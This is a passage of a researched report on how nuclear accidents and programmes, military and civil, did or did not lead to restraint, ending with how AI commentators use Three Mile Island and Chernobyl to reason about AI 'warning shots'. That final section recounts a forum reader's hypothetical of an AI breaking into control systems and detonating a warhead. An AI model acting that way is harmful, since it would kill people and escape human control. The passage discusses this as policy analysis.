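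Construction continued, and by 1967 the Navy had commissioned all 41 of its first-generation nuclear-powered missile submarines. Three Mile Island did not interrupt construction either, though the Navy also used pressurised water reactors. The Navy commissioned 62 attack submarines of the *Los Angeles* class between 1976 and 1996, and 18 larger missile submarines between 1981 and 1997.

The Navy's nuclear programme carried on while the power companies' slowed, even though the two often used the same manufacturers and operated under the same president and before the same public. Congress paid for submarines out of taxes, so a year's delay did not add interest to a private debt. The Navy needed no NRC licence or county evacuation plan, and it held no hearings for opponents. It also had no good substitute for nuclear submarines, which could stay submerged for months, while diesel submarines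 of the period had to come near the surface regularly for air.

By 1999 the Navy had retired all nine of its nuclear-powered cruisers, mainly to save money, since cruisers with ordinary engines could do the same work. It kept nuclear power for its submarines and largest aircraft carriers.

*Thresher* is an imperfect match for Three Mile Island, because its reactor did not melt or contaminate a populated area. American naval reactors are also much smaller than power reactors and have never had a known meltdown. The Soviet Navy had more serious reactor accidents. In July 1961 a reactor on the submarine K-19 lost its cooling in the North Atlantic. Crewmen rigged a new water supply from inside the reactor compartment, and eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks. The Navy repaired the submarine and kept it in service until 1990. In August 1985, eight months before Chernobyl, a reactor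 exploded during refuelling at Chazhma Bay near Vladivostok and killed ten men. The government kept both accidents secret for years and went on building nuclear submarines.

### Palomares and Thule

From the late 1950s the US Air Force kept some of its bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs on board, so that a surprise Soviet attack could not destroy all of them on the ground. In the early 1960s about a dozen were flying at any time. The flights continued after one of the bombers broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 and dropped two bombs, neither of which produced a nuclear explosion.

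On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft while refuelling above the Spanish village of Palomares, killing seven of the eleven airmen. Its four hydrogen bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. The third landed largely intact, and the US Navy took nearly three months to recover the fourth from the sea. American crews shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and plants to South Carolina for burial. Spain banned aircraft carrying nuclear weapons from its airspace.

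Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed ending the airborne alert that year. The alert cost more than $100 million a year, and new radars and missiles had made it less useful. The military chiefs objected, and the two sides compromised on four bombers a day. On 21 January 1968 one of those bombers caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland. One crewman died, and the explosives in all four of the plane's bombs went off, spreading plutonium over the ice. The crash embarrassed Denmark, which governed Greenland and officially allowed no nuclear weapons there. The US government ordered nuclear weapons off the alert flights within about a day, and the flights soon ended.

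By ending the flights, the United States gave up a military practice while it still feared the Soviet Union, but it lost very little military strength. By then it had 1,054 long-range missiles on land and 656 on submarines, and many bombers stayed loaded and ready on runways until 1991. Weapons laboratories also developed explosives that were much less likely to go off in a crash or fire, though these took decades to spread through the stockpile. The flights had continued after the Goldsboro accident in 1961, when the country had far fewer missiles. The later accidents helped McNamara win the argument for ending them, but the growth in missiles had already made his case much stronger.

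### The weapons reactors that closed

Some military reactors did close after Chernobyl. The N Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, had made plutonium since the 1960s and also supplied steam for generating electricity. Like the Chernobyl reactor, it had a graphite core and no full containment building, but losing water slowed its chain reaction, whereas in the Chernobyl design it sped the reaction up. The Department of Energy ordered safety reviews after Chernobyl and shut the reactor for improvements in January 1987. In February 1988 the department decided not to restart it. Energy Secretary John Herrington told Congress that the country was "awash in plutonium".

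Five reactors at Savannah River, in South Carolina, had made plutonium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the power of nuclear weapons. Two had closed for good before 1988. The Department of Energy had cut the power of the other three because of doubts about their emergency cooling. By August 1988 all three were shut, the last after operators struggled to explain its behaviour during a restart. That autumn congressional committees released a list of about 30 serious incidents over three decades, most of them unknown outside the programme. The department spent heavily on repairs and ran one reactor briefly in 1992, but it never resumed production.

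Falling military need for plutonium explains the N Reactor's fate well. Plutonium decays so slowly that material from old warheads can be reused in new ones, and the government had already closed Hanford's eight older reactors between 1964 and 1971 because it had enough. No famous accident prompted those closures. Chernobyl affected when the N Reactor stopped, and the plutonium surplus made it easy to keep the reactor shut.

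Savannah River is a harder case, because tritium has a half-life of about 12.3 years and someone has to keep replacing it. In 1988 officials still wanted more and were planning new reactors to make it. Safety problems therefore stopped production before the need had gone. But the Cold War then ended, and retired warheads became a source of tritium. The share of a stock left after t years is:

Share remaining = 0.5^(t / 12.3)

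About 43 percent of the tritium the United States had in 1988 remained in 2003. Over roughly the same period, its stockpile fell from about 22,000 warheads to about 10,000, or 45 percent of its earlier size. It could therefore go 15 years without making tritium and still supply most of the warheads it kept. In 2003 it began making tritium again in the Tennessee Valley Authority's civil reactor at Watts Bar, Tennessee. If the arms race had continued, the government would probably have repaired the old reactors or built new ones.

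Civilian needs can also keep reactors running. Russia stopped wanting the plutonium from its production reactors in the 1990s, but it ran the last three until 2008 and 2010 because they heated nearby cities and replacement plants were not ready.

### Conditions for retreat

The table compares these cases with the American and Italian retreats from civil nuclear power. "Substitute" means another way to get the same electricity, material or military capability at a cost the decision-makers would accept.

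| Case | Who paid | Who could block it | Secrecy | Substitute | Feared rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US power reactors after 1979 | Investors and customers | Lenders, courts, states, counties | Low | Coal, smaller producers, or building nothing | No | Retreat |
| Italy after 1986 | State utility | Voters and government | Low | Imported fuel and power | No | Retreat |
| France after 1986 | State utility | National government | Medium | Poor, given how much it relied on reactors | No | Slowdown from overcapacity |
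| South Korea after 1986 | State utility | National government | Medium | Poor | Not for civil power | Building continued |
| Windscale, 1957 | State | Prime minister | Partial | Newer reactors | Soviet Union | Two piles closed, production continued |
| Kyshtym, 1957 | State | Soviet leaders | Nearly total | None | United States | Production continued |
| *Thresher*, 1963 | State | President, Congress, Navy | Partial | None for submarines | Soviet Union | Safety reform |
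| Soviet naval reactors, 1961 and 1985 | State | Soviet leaders | Nearly total | None for submarines | United States | Building continued |
| Palomares and Thule, 1966 and 1968 | State | President, defence secretary, host countries | Partial | Missiles and bombers on runways | Soviet Union | Airborne alert ended |
| N Reactor, 1987 | State | Energy Department, Congress | Falling | Existing plutonium | Fading | Retreat |
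| Savannah River, 1988 | State | Energy Department, Congress | Falling | Tritium from retired warheads | Fading | Retreat |

Whenever a programme was cut back, someone with the power to stop it was willing to do so and could manage without what it produced. An accident could make people willing to stop a programme, but it could not give them the power to do so or a substitute for what the programme produced. The French protesters of 1977 were willing but had no power. Soviet villagers near Mayak had neither power nor information. American admirals had power over submarines after *Thresher* sank, but they had no other vessel that could do the same job.

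Governments sometimes gave up nuclear facilities they owned, as Italy did with its reactors and the United States with its weapons plants. But state ownership reduced the number of people whose refusal could end a project. For years at a time, a private American reactor needed lenders, a state commission, a federal licence and eventually a county's help with evacuation. A submarine needed money from Congress and the support of the Navy. The Soviet civil programme also fits this account, since it began to shrink when the public gained some influence over it.

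Governments that feared a rival seem to have protected a programme's capability more than any particular way of providing it. Britain gave up the Windscale piles but kept making plutonium, and the United States ended the alert flights but kept its ability to retaliate. Secrecy mostly delayed the consequences of accidents. It kept Kyshtym out of politics for decades, but the reactors at Savannah River were already in trouble when Congress exposed the site's record.

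This explanation rests on eleven cases, chosen partly because the accidents are well known. In the military cases before the late 1980s, state funding, fear of a rival and secrecy occurred together, so we cannot tell which mattered most. France helps a little because its civil programme survived without a military rival to justify it, but it had both state money and weak courts.

Judging whether a substitute existed is harder still, because once we know a country gave up nuclear power, we can easily conclude that it had one. Italy was also short of fuel, and Denmark depended more on imported energy than any other country in Koopmans and Duyvendak's comparison, yet both rejected reactors. By 1986 the important difference was how much each country had already built. France relied on its reactors too heavily to replace them quickly, while Italy had only three. France therefore lacked a substitute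 partly because its nuclear programme had already succeeded, and the programme might have been much easier to stop after an accident in 1975.

Demand, rather than the accidents, could also explain some of the pattern. A study of 70 large countries, summarised in *Why is nuclear power not used in more countries?* (IIIEE, Lund University), found that by the 1980s nuclear power had reached every rich or large country with fast-growing demand, except those with very large fossil fuel resources. By the 1990s few suitable new markets were left. South Korea's demand was still growing then, which may have mattered as much as its state utility.

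Civil and military nuclear programmes overlap. France's first reactors made plutonium for its bombs, and the agency that built them later helped to set safety standards for EDF. According to *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers*, 63 of the 66 power reactors under construction at the start of 2026 were either in countries with nuclear weapons or being built abroad by companies those countries controlled. The other three were in South Korea.

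## How lasting the restraint was, 2011 to 2026

By 2010 several European governments were moving back towards nuclear power. That year Sweden's parliament voted to let utilities replace old reactors, Italy's government was planning new ones, and Germany postponed the closure of its reactors. The Fukushima accident in March 2011 led Italy to abandon its plans and Germany to reverse the postponement.

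### Fukushima and Japan's long shutdown

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the north-eastern coast of Japan. The three reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site and knocked out nearly all the emergency power. Decay heat then melted fuel in all three cores, and hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings.

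The earthquake and tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people. Japan's government has attributed one worker's death to radiation, and UNSCEAR found no harm to residents' health that it could trace directly to radiation. The evacuation was far deadlier than the radiation. More than 150,000 people left their homes, and officials attribute over 2,000 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture, mostly of elderly people, to the hardships that followed the disaster.

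Japan's 54 reactors supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. Japanese reactors have to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and as each one stopped, the authorities would not let it start again. By May 2012 none was running, although no law had ordered them all to close. The government set up a new regulator that September, and the first reactor to meet its standards restarted in August 2015.

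Prefectural governors have no formal veto over restarts, but utilities wait for their consent, which gives the governors much the same power that Suffolk County had over Shoreham. Courts have also sometimes ordered reactors to stop. Owners have scrapped 21 of the 54 reactors. Of the other 33, 18 were still in long-term outage in mid-2026, according to *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green, 2026), a critic's summary of the annual *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*. Tokyo Electric Power, which owned Fukushima Daiichi and came under state control in 2012, did not restart any of its reactors until January 2026.

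China's pause was much shorter. Five days after the earthquake, the government suspended approvals of new reactors and ordered safety checks, but work continued on reactors already under construction. It resumed approvals in October 2012, but only for coastal sites. Zaremba (2026) points out in *China Will Dominate Global Nuclear Energy Through 2035, Analyst Says* that China has added 34 gigawatts of nuclear capacity over the past decade, while the United States has added one plant.

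### Germany and Italy

Germany passed its phase-out law in 2002, nine years before Fukushima, although the phase-out is often described as a response to that accident. The Social Democrats, who had adopted the goal after Chernobyl, passed the law in coalition with the Greens, and utilities had closed two reactors under it by 2005. Belgium passed its own phase-out law in 2003. Hinderstein writes that phase-outs in Germany, Switzerland and Belgium took root only after 2011, but of the three, this is right only for Switzerland.

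In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's 17 remaining reactors by an average of 12 years. Three days after the tsunami of March 2011, Merkel suspended the extension, and she soon ordered the oldest reactors to stop. Before the end of the month the Greens had won control of Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party had governed since 1953. In June parliament voted 513 to 79 to close eight reactors at once and the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three ran until 15 April 2023 because Russia had cut off most of its gas supplies to Germany. Fukushima therefore led Germany to restore and speed up a phase-out that Merkel had weakened only months earlier.

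The utilities were mostly investor-owned, but the state made the decision and later agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion in compensation. The public bore a larger cost. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha used hourly data on power plants to predict how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly because air pollution from the extra coal shortened people's lives. An earlier version of the study estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

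These figures depend on how many deaths a given amount of pollution causes and on the monetary value assigned to each death. They also hold the rest of the power system fixed, though the phase-out may have strengthened support for wind and solar power. Even so, Jarvis and colleagues conclude that avoiding the risk of an accident could justify the closures only if that risk was much larger than usually estimated.

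Italians voted on nuclear power again in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident. About 94 percent chose to repeal the law allowing new reactors, on a turnout of about 55 percent. That share overstates support for repeal, because an Italian referendum fails if turnout is below half, so supporters of nuclear power had good reason to stay at home. Even so, just over half of the whole electorate voted for repeal. Italy had no working reactors, so voters could reject nuclear power without replacing any electricity.

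### Which restrictions remain

Many of these restrictions have since weakened, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and gas prices soared in Europe. The table shows their status in late 2026.

| Place | Restriction | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 2003 phase-out law | Parliament repealed it in May 2025, but five of seven reactors have closed |
| Italy | Referendums of 1987 and 2011 | Parliament passed a law in September 2026 that allows for new rules, but no reactor |
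| Switzerland | Ban on new plants, approved by voters in 2017 | Parliament voted in June 2026 to lift it, and opponents have demanded a referendum |
| Sweden | Limit of ten reactors, at existing sites only | Parliament removed both limits from January 2024 |
| Denmark | Exclusion from energy plans since 1985 | The government began studying small reactors in 2025 |
| Taiwan | Phase-out | The last reactor closed in May 2025, and a possible reversal has begun |
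| Germany | Phase-out | The last three reactors closed in April 2023 |
| Illinois | 1987 moratorium | The state lifted it for small reactors in 2023 and for large ones in 2026 |
| California | 1976 moratorium | In 2022 the state let its last plant run longer but kept the moratorium |

Several other American states have also repealed moratoriums, including Wisconsin in 2016, Kentucky in 2017 and West Virginia in 2022.

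Belgium's parliament repealed the nuclear phase-out too late to keep most of the country's reactors open. World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) lists the closures, including two in the months after the repeal. The government now wants to buy all seven reactors from their owner, the French company Engie, to keep the last two running and build more. The two sides still disagree about the price and have given themselves until 12 December 2026 to settle. Prime Minister Bart De Wever has drafted laws to force a sale if the talks fail, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026).

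Italy's Senate gave final approval to its law on returning to nuclear energy on 23 September 2026, by 81 votes to 51. The government has 12 months to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites. ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that the government wants small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories. Industry estimates put the cost of a 300-megawatt unit at €3 billion to €6 billion, or €10,000 to €20,000 per kilowatt. Italy has no permanent store for the waste from its old reactors.

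Swiss voters will probably make the final decision on new nuclear plants, as they did in 1990. Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026) reported parliament's decision in June to lift the ban on new plants. By October an alliance of left-wing and centrist parties had collected more than 131,800 signatures against it, over the 50,000 needed to force a vote. The vote could take place on 28 February 2027. According to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026), the campaign is likely to focus on winter electricity, since Switzerland had to import about a fifth of what it used last winter.

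Taiwan's nuclear phase-out initially continued despite a shift in public opinion. In August 2025, three months after the last reactor closed, about 74 percent of those voting in a referendum supported restarting it, but the proposal failed because too few people took part. The state power company has since begun work towards a restart, which nuclear-news' *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026 is out* (2026) describes as a potential reversal of the phase-out.

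### Where reactors are being built

Few of the countries that lifted restrictions have started building reactors. Of the 66 reactors under construction at the start of 2026, about half were in China, and none were in Belgium, Italy, Switzerland or Sweden. LB.ua's *Атомного ренесансу не існує є лише Китай та росія* (2026), a Ukrainian commentary on the *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*, observes that nearly all notable construction is in China or involves Russia's nuclear industry.

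The industry and its critics use much the same figures to reach opposite conclusions. World Nuclear News' *Fresh record set for nuclear generation in 2025* (2026) reports that the world's reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, and that capacity would more than triple by 2050 if every country met its targets. Green replies that output outside China was 369 terawatt-hours lower than in 2006. The world total was about 40 terawatt-hours higher than in 2006, so China's output must have grown by about 409. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has halved, from 17.5 percent in 1996 to 8.8 percent. Seven reactors closed in 2025 and only four started up. At least four of the closures, three in Belgium and one in Taiwan, resulted from phase-out policies that politicians were already trying to reverse.

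More than 20 countries promised in 2023 to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. nuclear-news' *The state of nuclear power in 2026* (2026), a repost of an essay by the economist John Quiggin, counts only one resulting final investment decision, for two reactors at Sizewell C in England. That count is slightly too low, because Ontario approved a small reactor at Darlington in May 2025. But both projects depend heavily on public money, and Sizewell C will not open before the late 2030s.

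### Three Mile Island Unit 1

The United States has moved fastest by reopening old plants, including Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, which is next to the reactor that melted in 1979. Unit 1 was shut for refuelling on the day of the accident, and its owner could not restart it until 1985. People in three nearby counties had opposed the restart by about two to one in a non-binding vote in 1982. The reactor ran for 34 years after it restarted.

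Three Mile Island's Unit 1 closed on 20 September 2019 because it was losing money, although its licence was valid until 2034. *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close?* (Pell, Hearty and Allard, 2022) traces the loss mainly to fracking, which had made natural gas very cheap in Pennsylvania. The state had opened its electricity market to competition in 1996, so the owner could no longer count on a commission to set prices that covered its costs. From 2014 the reactor's bids were too high to win in the regional auctions for future supply. New York and New Jersey subsidised their reactors, but a similar bill in Pennsylvania never reached a vote.

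The American Petroleum Institute helped pay for a campaign against that bill. This was more direct fossil-fuel lobbying against a reactor than any Makarin and colleagues found after Chernobyl, though cheap gas had already made the plant unprofitable. Local people mostly did not mind either way. In a poll that March, 55 percent of Pennsylvania voters wanted nuclear energy in the state's long-term plans.

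Five years later electricity demand was rising again, partly because of AI data centres. In September 2024 the reactor's owner, Constellation, announced that Microsoft would buy its output for 20 years. Constellation renamed the plant the Crane Clean Energy Center and estimated that restarting it would cost about $1.6 billion. The federal government has lent $1 billion of that.

The reactor had not restarted by late 2026. In June the federal energy regulator let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of grid connection rights to it from a plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). In September the NRC finished its environmental review and found no significant impact. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reports that Constellation still needed an exemption and three licence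 amendments, and expected to deliver 835 megawatts in 2027. The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward 2027* (2026) reports that some neighbours were still worried around the time of a July public meeting on emergency planning.

Two other closed plants, Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa, are preparing to reopen. Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) reports that federal lending for all three totals up to $4.4 billion and that no commercial reactor is known to have generated power again after its owner began decommissioning it. Palisades is the furthest along. Its owner started loading fuel in August 2026 but paused after one fuel assembly tilted.

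All three plants had closed mainly because their electricity cost too much, so their return reverses financial decisions, not restraint that followed an accident. It also shows that a site's association with the accident no longer deters a large company or the government from investing there.

### The overhaul of the NRC

Washington has also set out to make new reactors easier to license. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which both parties supported and which told the NRC to work more efficiently. President Trump went much further on 23 May 2025 with four executive orders on nuclear power. They set a goal of 400 gigawatts of capacity by 2050, about four times the present level, and called for work on ten large reactors to be under way by 2030.

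One of the orders gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and required it to rewrite its regulations. Trump also directed it to reconsider two principles of radiation protection. One is the linear no-threshold model, which researchers had used to project Chernobyl's cancer deaths. The other, known as ALARA, requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when those doses are already below the legal limit.

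The dispute over the agency's independence began before these orders, in February 2025, when Trump required independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit important rules to the White House for review. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without giving a specific reason. The administration argues that an elected president should control the agencies that carry out federal law. Critics answer that Congress broke up the AEC in the 1970s so that the officials who judged the safety of reactors would not also be responsible for promoting them.

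In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that demand for AI is putting unsafe pressure on regulators. They object that nobody has a tested replacement for the two radiation principles. They also criticise plans to draft licensing documents with language models, because applicants are supposed to understand and explain why a plant is safe, and a small mistake could have serious consequences. They doubt that hurrying will work, since nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years and only five small modular reactors are operating anywhere.

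Supporters of faster licensing can point to the 1980s, when a finished plant waiting for a licence could cost its owner more than a million dollars a day in interest. Larson (2026) argues in *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate* that the three restarts show regulators can move quickly when the government wants them to. But the restarts are a fairly easy test, because the NRC had licensed and inspected these reactors for decades. Regulators reviewing a new design face questions that nobody has answered yet, as they did with the large reactors of the 1960s.

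The two sides disagree more about standards than about deadlines. The NRC could speed up reviews without allowing anyone a higher radiation dose, by hiring more reviewers or by no longer repeating reviews of a design it has already approved. Relaxing the dose rules might save little time if most of a project's delays happen during construction. Hinderstein, who supports nuclear power, adds that an accident at a new type of reactor would probably set the whole industry back again.

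### What Vogtle cost

Reactors can run years late and far over budget even after they are licensed, as two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia did. Georgia Power and its partners applied for a combined licence for the two Westinghouse reactors in March 2008, and the NRC granted it in February 2012. The owners expected the reactors to open in 2016 and 2017 at a cost of about $14 billion. The reactors opened in July 2023 and April 2024 and cost about $35 billion.

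Licensing therefore took just under four years, and construction took another twelve. An 18-month limit would have saved about two and a half years, at a stage when the owners had spent little of the money. Regulation contributed to the later trouble, because a 2009 rule on aircraft crashes led Westinghouse to redesign the building around the reactor. But workers also had to correct faulty factory-made sections, and engineers were still finishing parts of the design during construction, as in the 1970s. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. That summer, the owners of two reactors of the same design in South Carolina abandoned them after spending about $9 billion.

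Restarting Three Mile Island's Unit 1 would cost $1.6 billion for 835 megawatts, or about $1,900 per kilowatt, roughly an eighth of Vogtle's $15,700. This explains why American companies have prioritized old reactors. The government is also offering Constellation a $5 billion loan to raise the output of 15 working reactors. Canary Media's *The DOE announces $5B loan to Constellation for nuclear uprates* describes such upgrades as far faster than building new reactors. But few closed reactors are left to reopen, so meeting the 400-gigawatt goal would require hundreds of new reactors of ordinary size.

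### Opinion recovered faster than the industry

American opinion hardly reacted to Fukushima. Gallup found 57 percent in favour of nuclear energy in a poll taken days before the accident, and again a year later. Support fell to a low of 44 percent in 2016, when oil and gas were cheap, and was back to 61 percent in 2025. The Pew Research Center found that support for building more plants rose from 43 percent in 2020 to 59 percent in 2025. In Germany, 59 percent of people polled by the broadcaster ARD in April 2023 said that closing the last reactors was wrong. An Italian survey in June 2026 found about 55 percent in favour of new types of reactor, with the strongest support among people too young to remember Chernobyl.

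The timing suggests that energy prices and supply did more to change people's minds than reassurance about safety. European governments reconsidered after the invasion of Ukraine, and American ones when electricity demand began to rise after more than a decade of very little growth. Concern about climate change had also persuaded some former opponents. The fear may not have gone for good, since most of these polls measure opinion of reactors in general rather than of one nearby.

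Skills and suppliers have been slower to return. Vogtle's owners had to train thousands of workers who had never built a reactor, and they bought the reactor vessels from Doosan in South Korea. Germany is dismantling its plants, and in October 2025 demolition crews blew up the cooling towers at the Gundremmingen plant, which had closed less than four years earlier.

France also lost much of its experience in building reactors, although it never turned against nuclear power. After two decades of building very little, EDF began a reactor at Flamanville in Normandy in 2007, planning to open it in 2012 at a cost of €3.3 billion. Faulty welds and other problems delayed the opening until December 2024, and EDF put the final cost at €13.2 billion before interest.

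## What writers on AI infer from the two accidents

Writers on AI have cited Three Mile Island and Chernobyl for years, usually to predict what would follow a "warning shot", an AI accident that does visible harm but stops short of a final catastrophe. Some expect and hope that such an accident would bring restraint. Others fear that it would, and some doubt that governments would learn anything.

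### An accident with someone to blame

The hopeful reading of Three Mile Island is that an AI accident might alarm the public even if it killed few people and few people understood the technology. The 1979 accident released very little radiation, yet it turned many Americans against new reactors and led the NRC to rewrite its rules. Confusion may have added to the fear, since 36 percent of respondents in one poll that year thought the accident would produce a mushroom cloud.

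People who take this view ask why Three Mile Island provoked such a strong reaction when earlier accidents had not. They point to television, which gave the accident about 40 percent of its evening news in the first week, and to *The China Syndrome*, which had primed the audience. They also stress the public's distrust of the company and the anti-nuclear movement's alliances with environmentalists and opponents of nuclear weapons. They advise people worried about AI to prepare in similar ways, by releasing realistic fiction, appealing to public suspicion of large technology companies, finding allies who object to AI for other reasons, and drafting policies in advance.

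Distrust alone cannot have been enough to stop reactor construction. Most French people polled after Three Mile Island expected the authorities to hide the truth about a similar accident in France, yet EDF kept building. The French anti-nuclear movement lacked a strong political ally, but it also lacked courts and licensing hearings that could stop a reactor. The weakest step in the argument is from public alarm to cancelled reactors, because American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident. Careful supporters of the hopeful reading accept this and add that a single case is weak evidence.

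*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the dangers of advanced AI, responds to the claim that governments shrugged off COVID-19 and would shrug off an AI disaster too. It argues that a pandemic looks like an act of nature, but a reactor accident gives people a company to blame, and so would an AI disaster. The post predicts that AI research would nearly shut down if the media could blame one laboratory for millions of deaths. It says the response might be as clumsy as the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which included "a war in the wrong country", but would still make it much harder for anyone to build something similar.

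Some of the post's nuclear history is wrong. Before 1979 the industry's supporters called a meltdown very unlikely, not impossible. The post also blames regulation after the accident for making new plants uneconomic, but orders had already collapsed by 1975.

Readers who replied to the post raised a more serious problem, that nobody may know whom to blame. In one reader's scenario, a nuclear warhead goes off in a city. Some experts blame an AI that broke into the control systems, while others suspect human hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later there is a fairly convincing case that an AI did it, but the news has moved on and nobody knows which AI. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, everyone knew whose reactor it was. Another reader pointed out that nuclear regulation had largely spared the military. Similar rules for AI might stop the public from buying powerful chips while the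 laboratories carried on.

### Technologies that nobody built

Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that technological restraint is more common than people think, with or without an accident. Maas lists dozens of technologies that governments and companies delayed or abandoned, including nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons for spreading radioactive dust, and a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them.

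Maas gives two reasons why people overlook such cases. Dangerous weapons that nobody built are largely forgotten, unlike those that exist. And once a government has dropped a technology, people tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it.

Maas acknowledges that cost, infighting or a better alternative explains many of the decisions in the survey, and that outside pressure or genuine concern about risk explains only a few. France's hovertrains, for instance, were abandoned because of conflicts of interest among the country's elite. Many of the examples are therefore not restraint in response to a technology's harms, and a list of abandoned technologies cannot show how common restraint is without a matching list of those that went ahead. The survey does show that technologies are sometimes abandoned despite strategic pressure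 to build them. Maas is cautious about extending this to AI. Giving up a technology was easier when it would take a long time to pay off, had no profitable uses along the way and belonged to a single institution, and AI fits these conditions poorly.

AI Impacts, which produced the case study of nuclear power in Italy and elsewhere, also studied two other technologies that people have held back: geoengineering, which could cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises the three studies and concludes that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them. Regulators have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something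 that goes wrong but rarely for blocking something good. Limits on a technology's use can also slow its development. Costs normally fall as companies build more of something, so a country that builds few reactors has little chance to learn to build them cheaply.

Korzekwa attributes a tenfold rise in the cost of building American nuclear plants to safety oversight. The evidence from the period of the accidents doesn't support an effect that large. In Komanoff's figures, costs excluding interest and inflation roughly quadrupled between 1971 and the mid-1980s, from all causes combined.

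More fundamentally, Korzekwa questions whether anyone was really tempted in any of the three cases. More reactors would benefit society, but much of the benefit would be better health from cleaner air, which a utility cannot charge people for. Korzekwa does not know whether the temptation was worth closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and calls such uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance.

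The finances of American utilities strengthen this doubt. Shareholders had more to lose from a new reactor than to gain, so many companies that gave up reactors were avoiding a bad investment. Korzekwa expects the value of AI to be easier to capture, and cites Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as a sign that companies agree. If so, restraint would be harder to achieve with AI than with reactors. It might also need to be stricter, because a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, while the danger from reactors grows with their number.

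### Fear of a backlash

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sees restraint as the danger. Its commentary *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), which Just Security published in full, argues that a large AI disaster could turn the public against the technology, bring in heavy regulation and let China overtake the United States. CNAS therefore wants the government to work on safety before anything goes wrong. It recommends keeping the government's experts at the AI Safety Institute, a federal office that tests advanced models and that the Trump administration reportedly planned to dismantle. It also wants the government to collect reports of AI incidents in one place and agree with companies in advance on who would do what in a crisis.

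The commentary relies on a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide, which it links to Three Mile Island, and on the statistic that countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build reactors after Chernobyl than before it. The 72 percent figure is a poor measure of the accident's effect, because construction was already slowing and Csereklyei found no effect outside the United States. Chernobyl did reduce construction elsewhere, but probably by only a few reactors a year. The commentary also presents the closure of all 17 German reactors as a response to Fukushima, although Germany had passed its phase-out law nine years earlier.

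The history of nuclear power better supports the proposal for incident reports. With a shared record of incidents, the operators at Three Mile Island might have learned the lesson of Davis-Besse before the accident.

In the commentary, CNAS's concern about China is hard to reconcile with its fear of a backlash. If AI matters as much to national security as CNAS believes, the US government would have strong reasons to protect it after an accident, as it protected the nuclear submarine program after *Thresher* sank.

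An earlier CNAS commentary, *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), uses Chernobyl to suggest where an AI disaster might start. It blames the accident on failures of simple safety measures and says an authoritarian government made it worse by mishandling the crisis. Soviet secrecy did make Chernobyl more harmful, but democratic governments have hidden information too, as Britain's did when Macmillan withheld the full report on the Windscale fire.

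### Doubts that governments learn

Soares (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, argues from COVID-19 rather than nuclear power. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In early 2021 he urged people concerned about AI to treat the pandemic as a practice run and see whether they could get governments to ban gain-of-function research. In this research, scientists make viruses more infectious or deadly in order to study them.

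Gain-of-function research should have been easy for governments to restrict after the COVID-19 pandemic began. It had no large industry behind it, and much of its money came from governments. AI has enormous commercial backing, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe from it is more abstract. Yet more than two years into the pandemic, the US government was still funding gain-of-function research. Soares concludes that anyone who expects governments to act sensibly after an AI accident must explain why they would do better than they did in this case.

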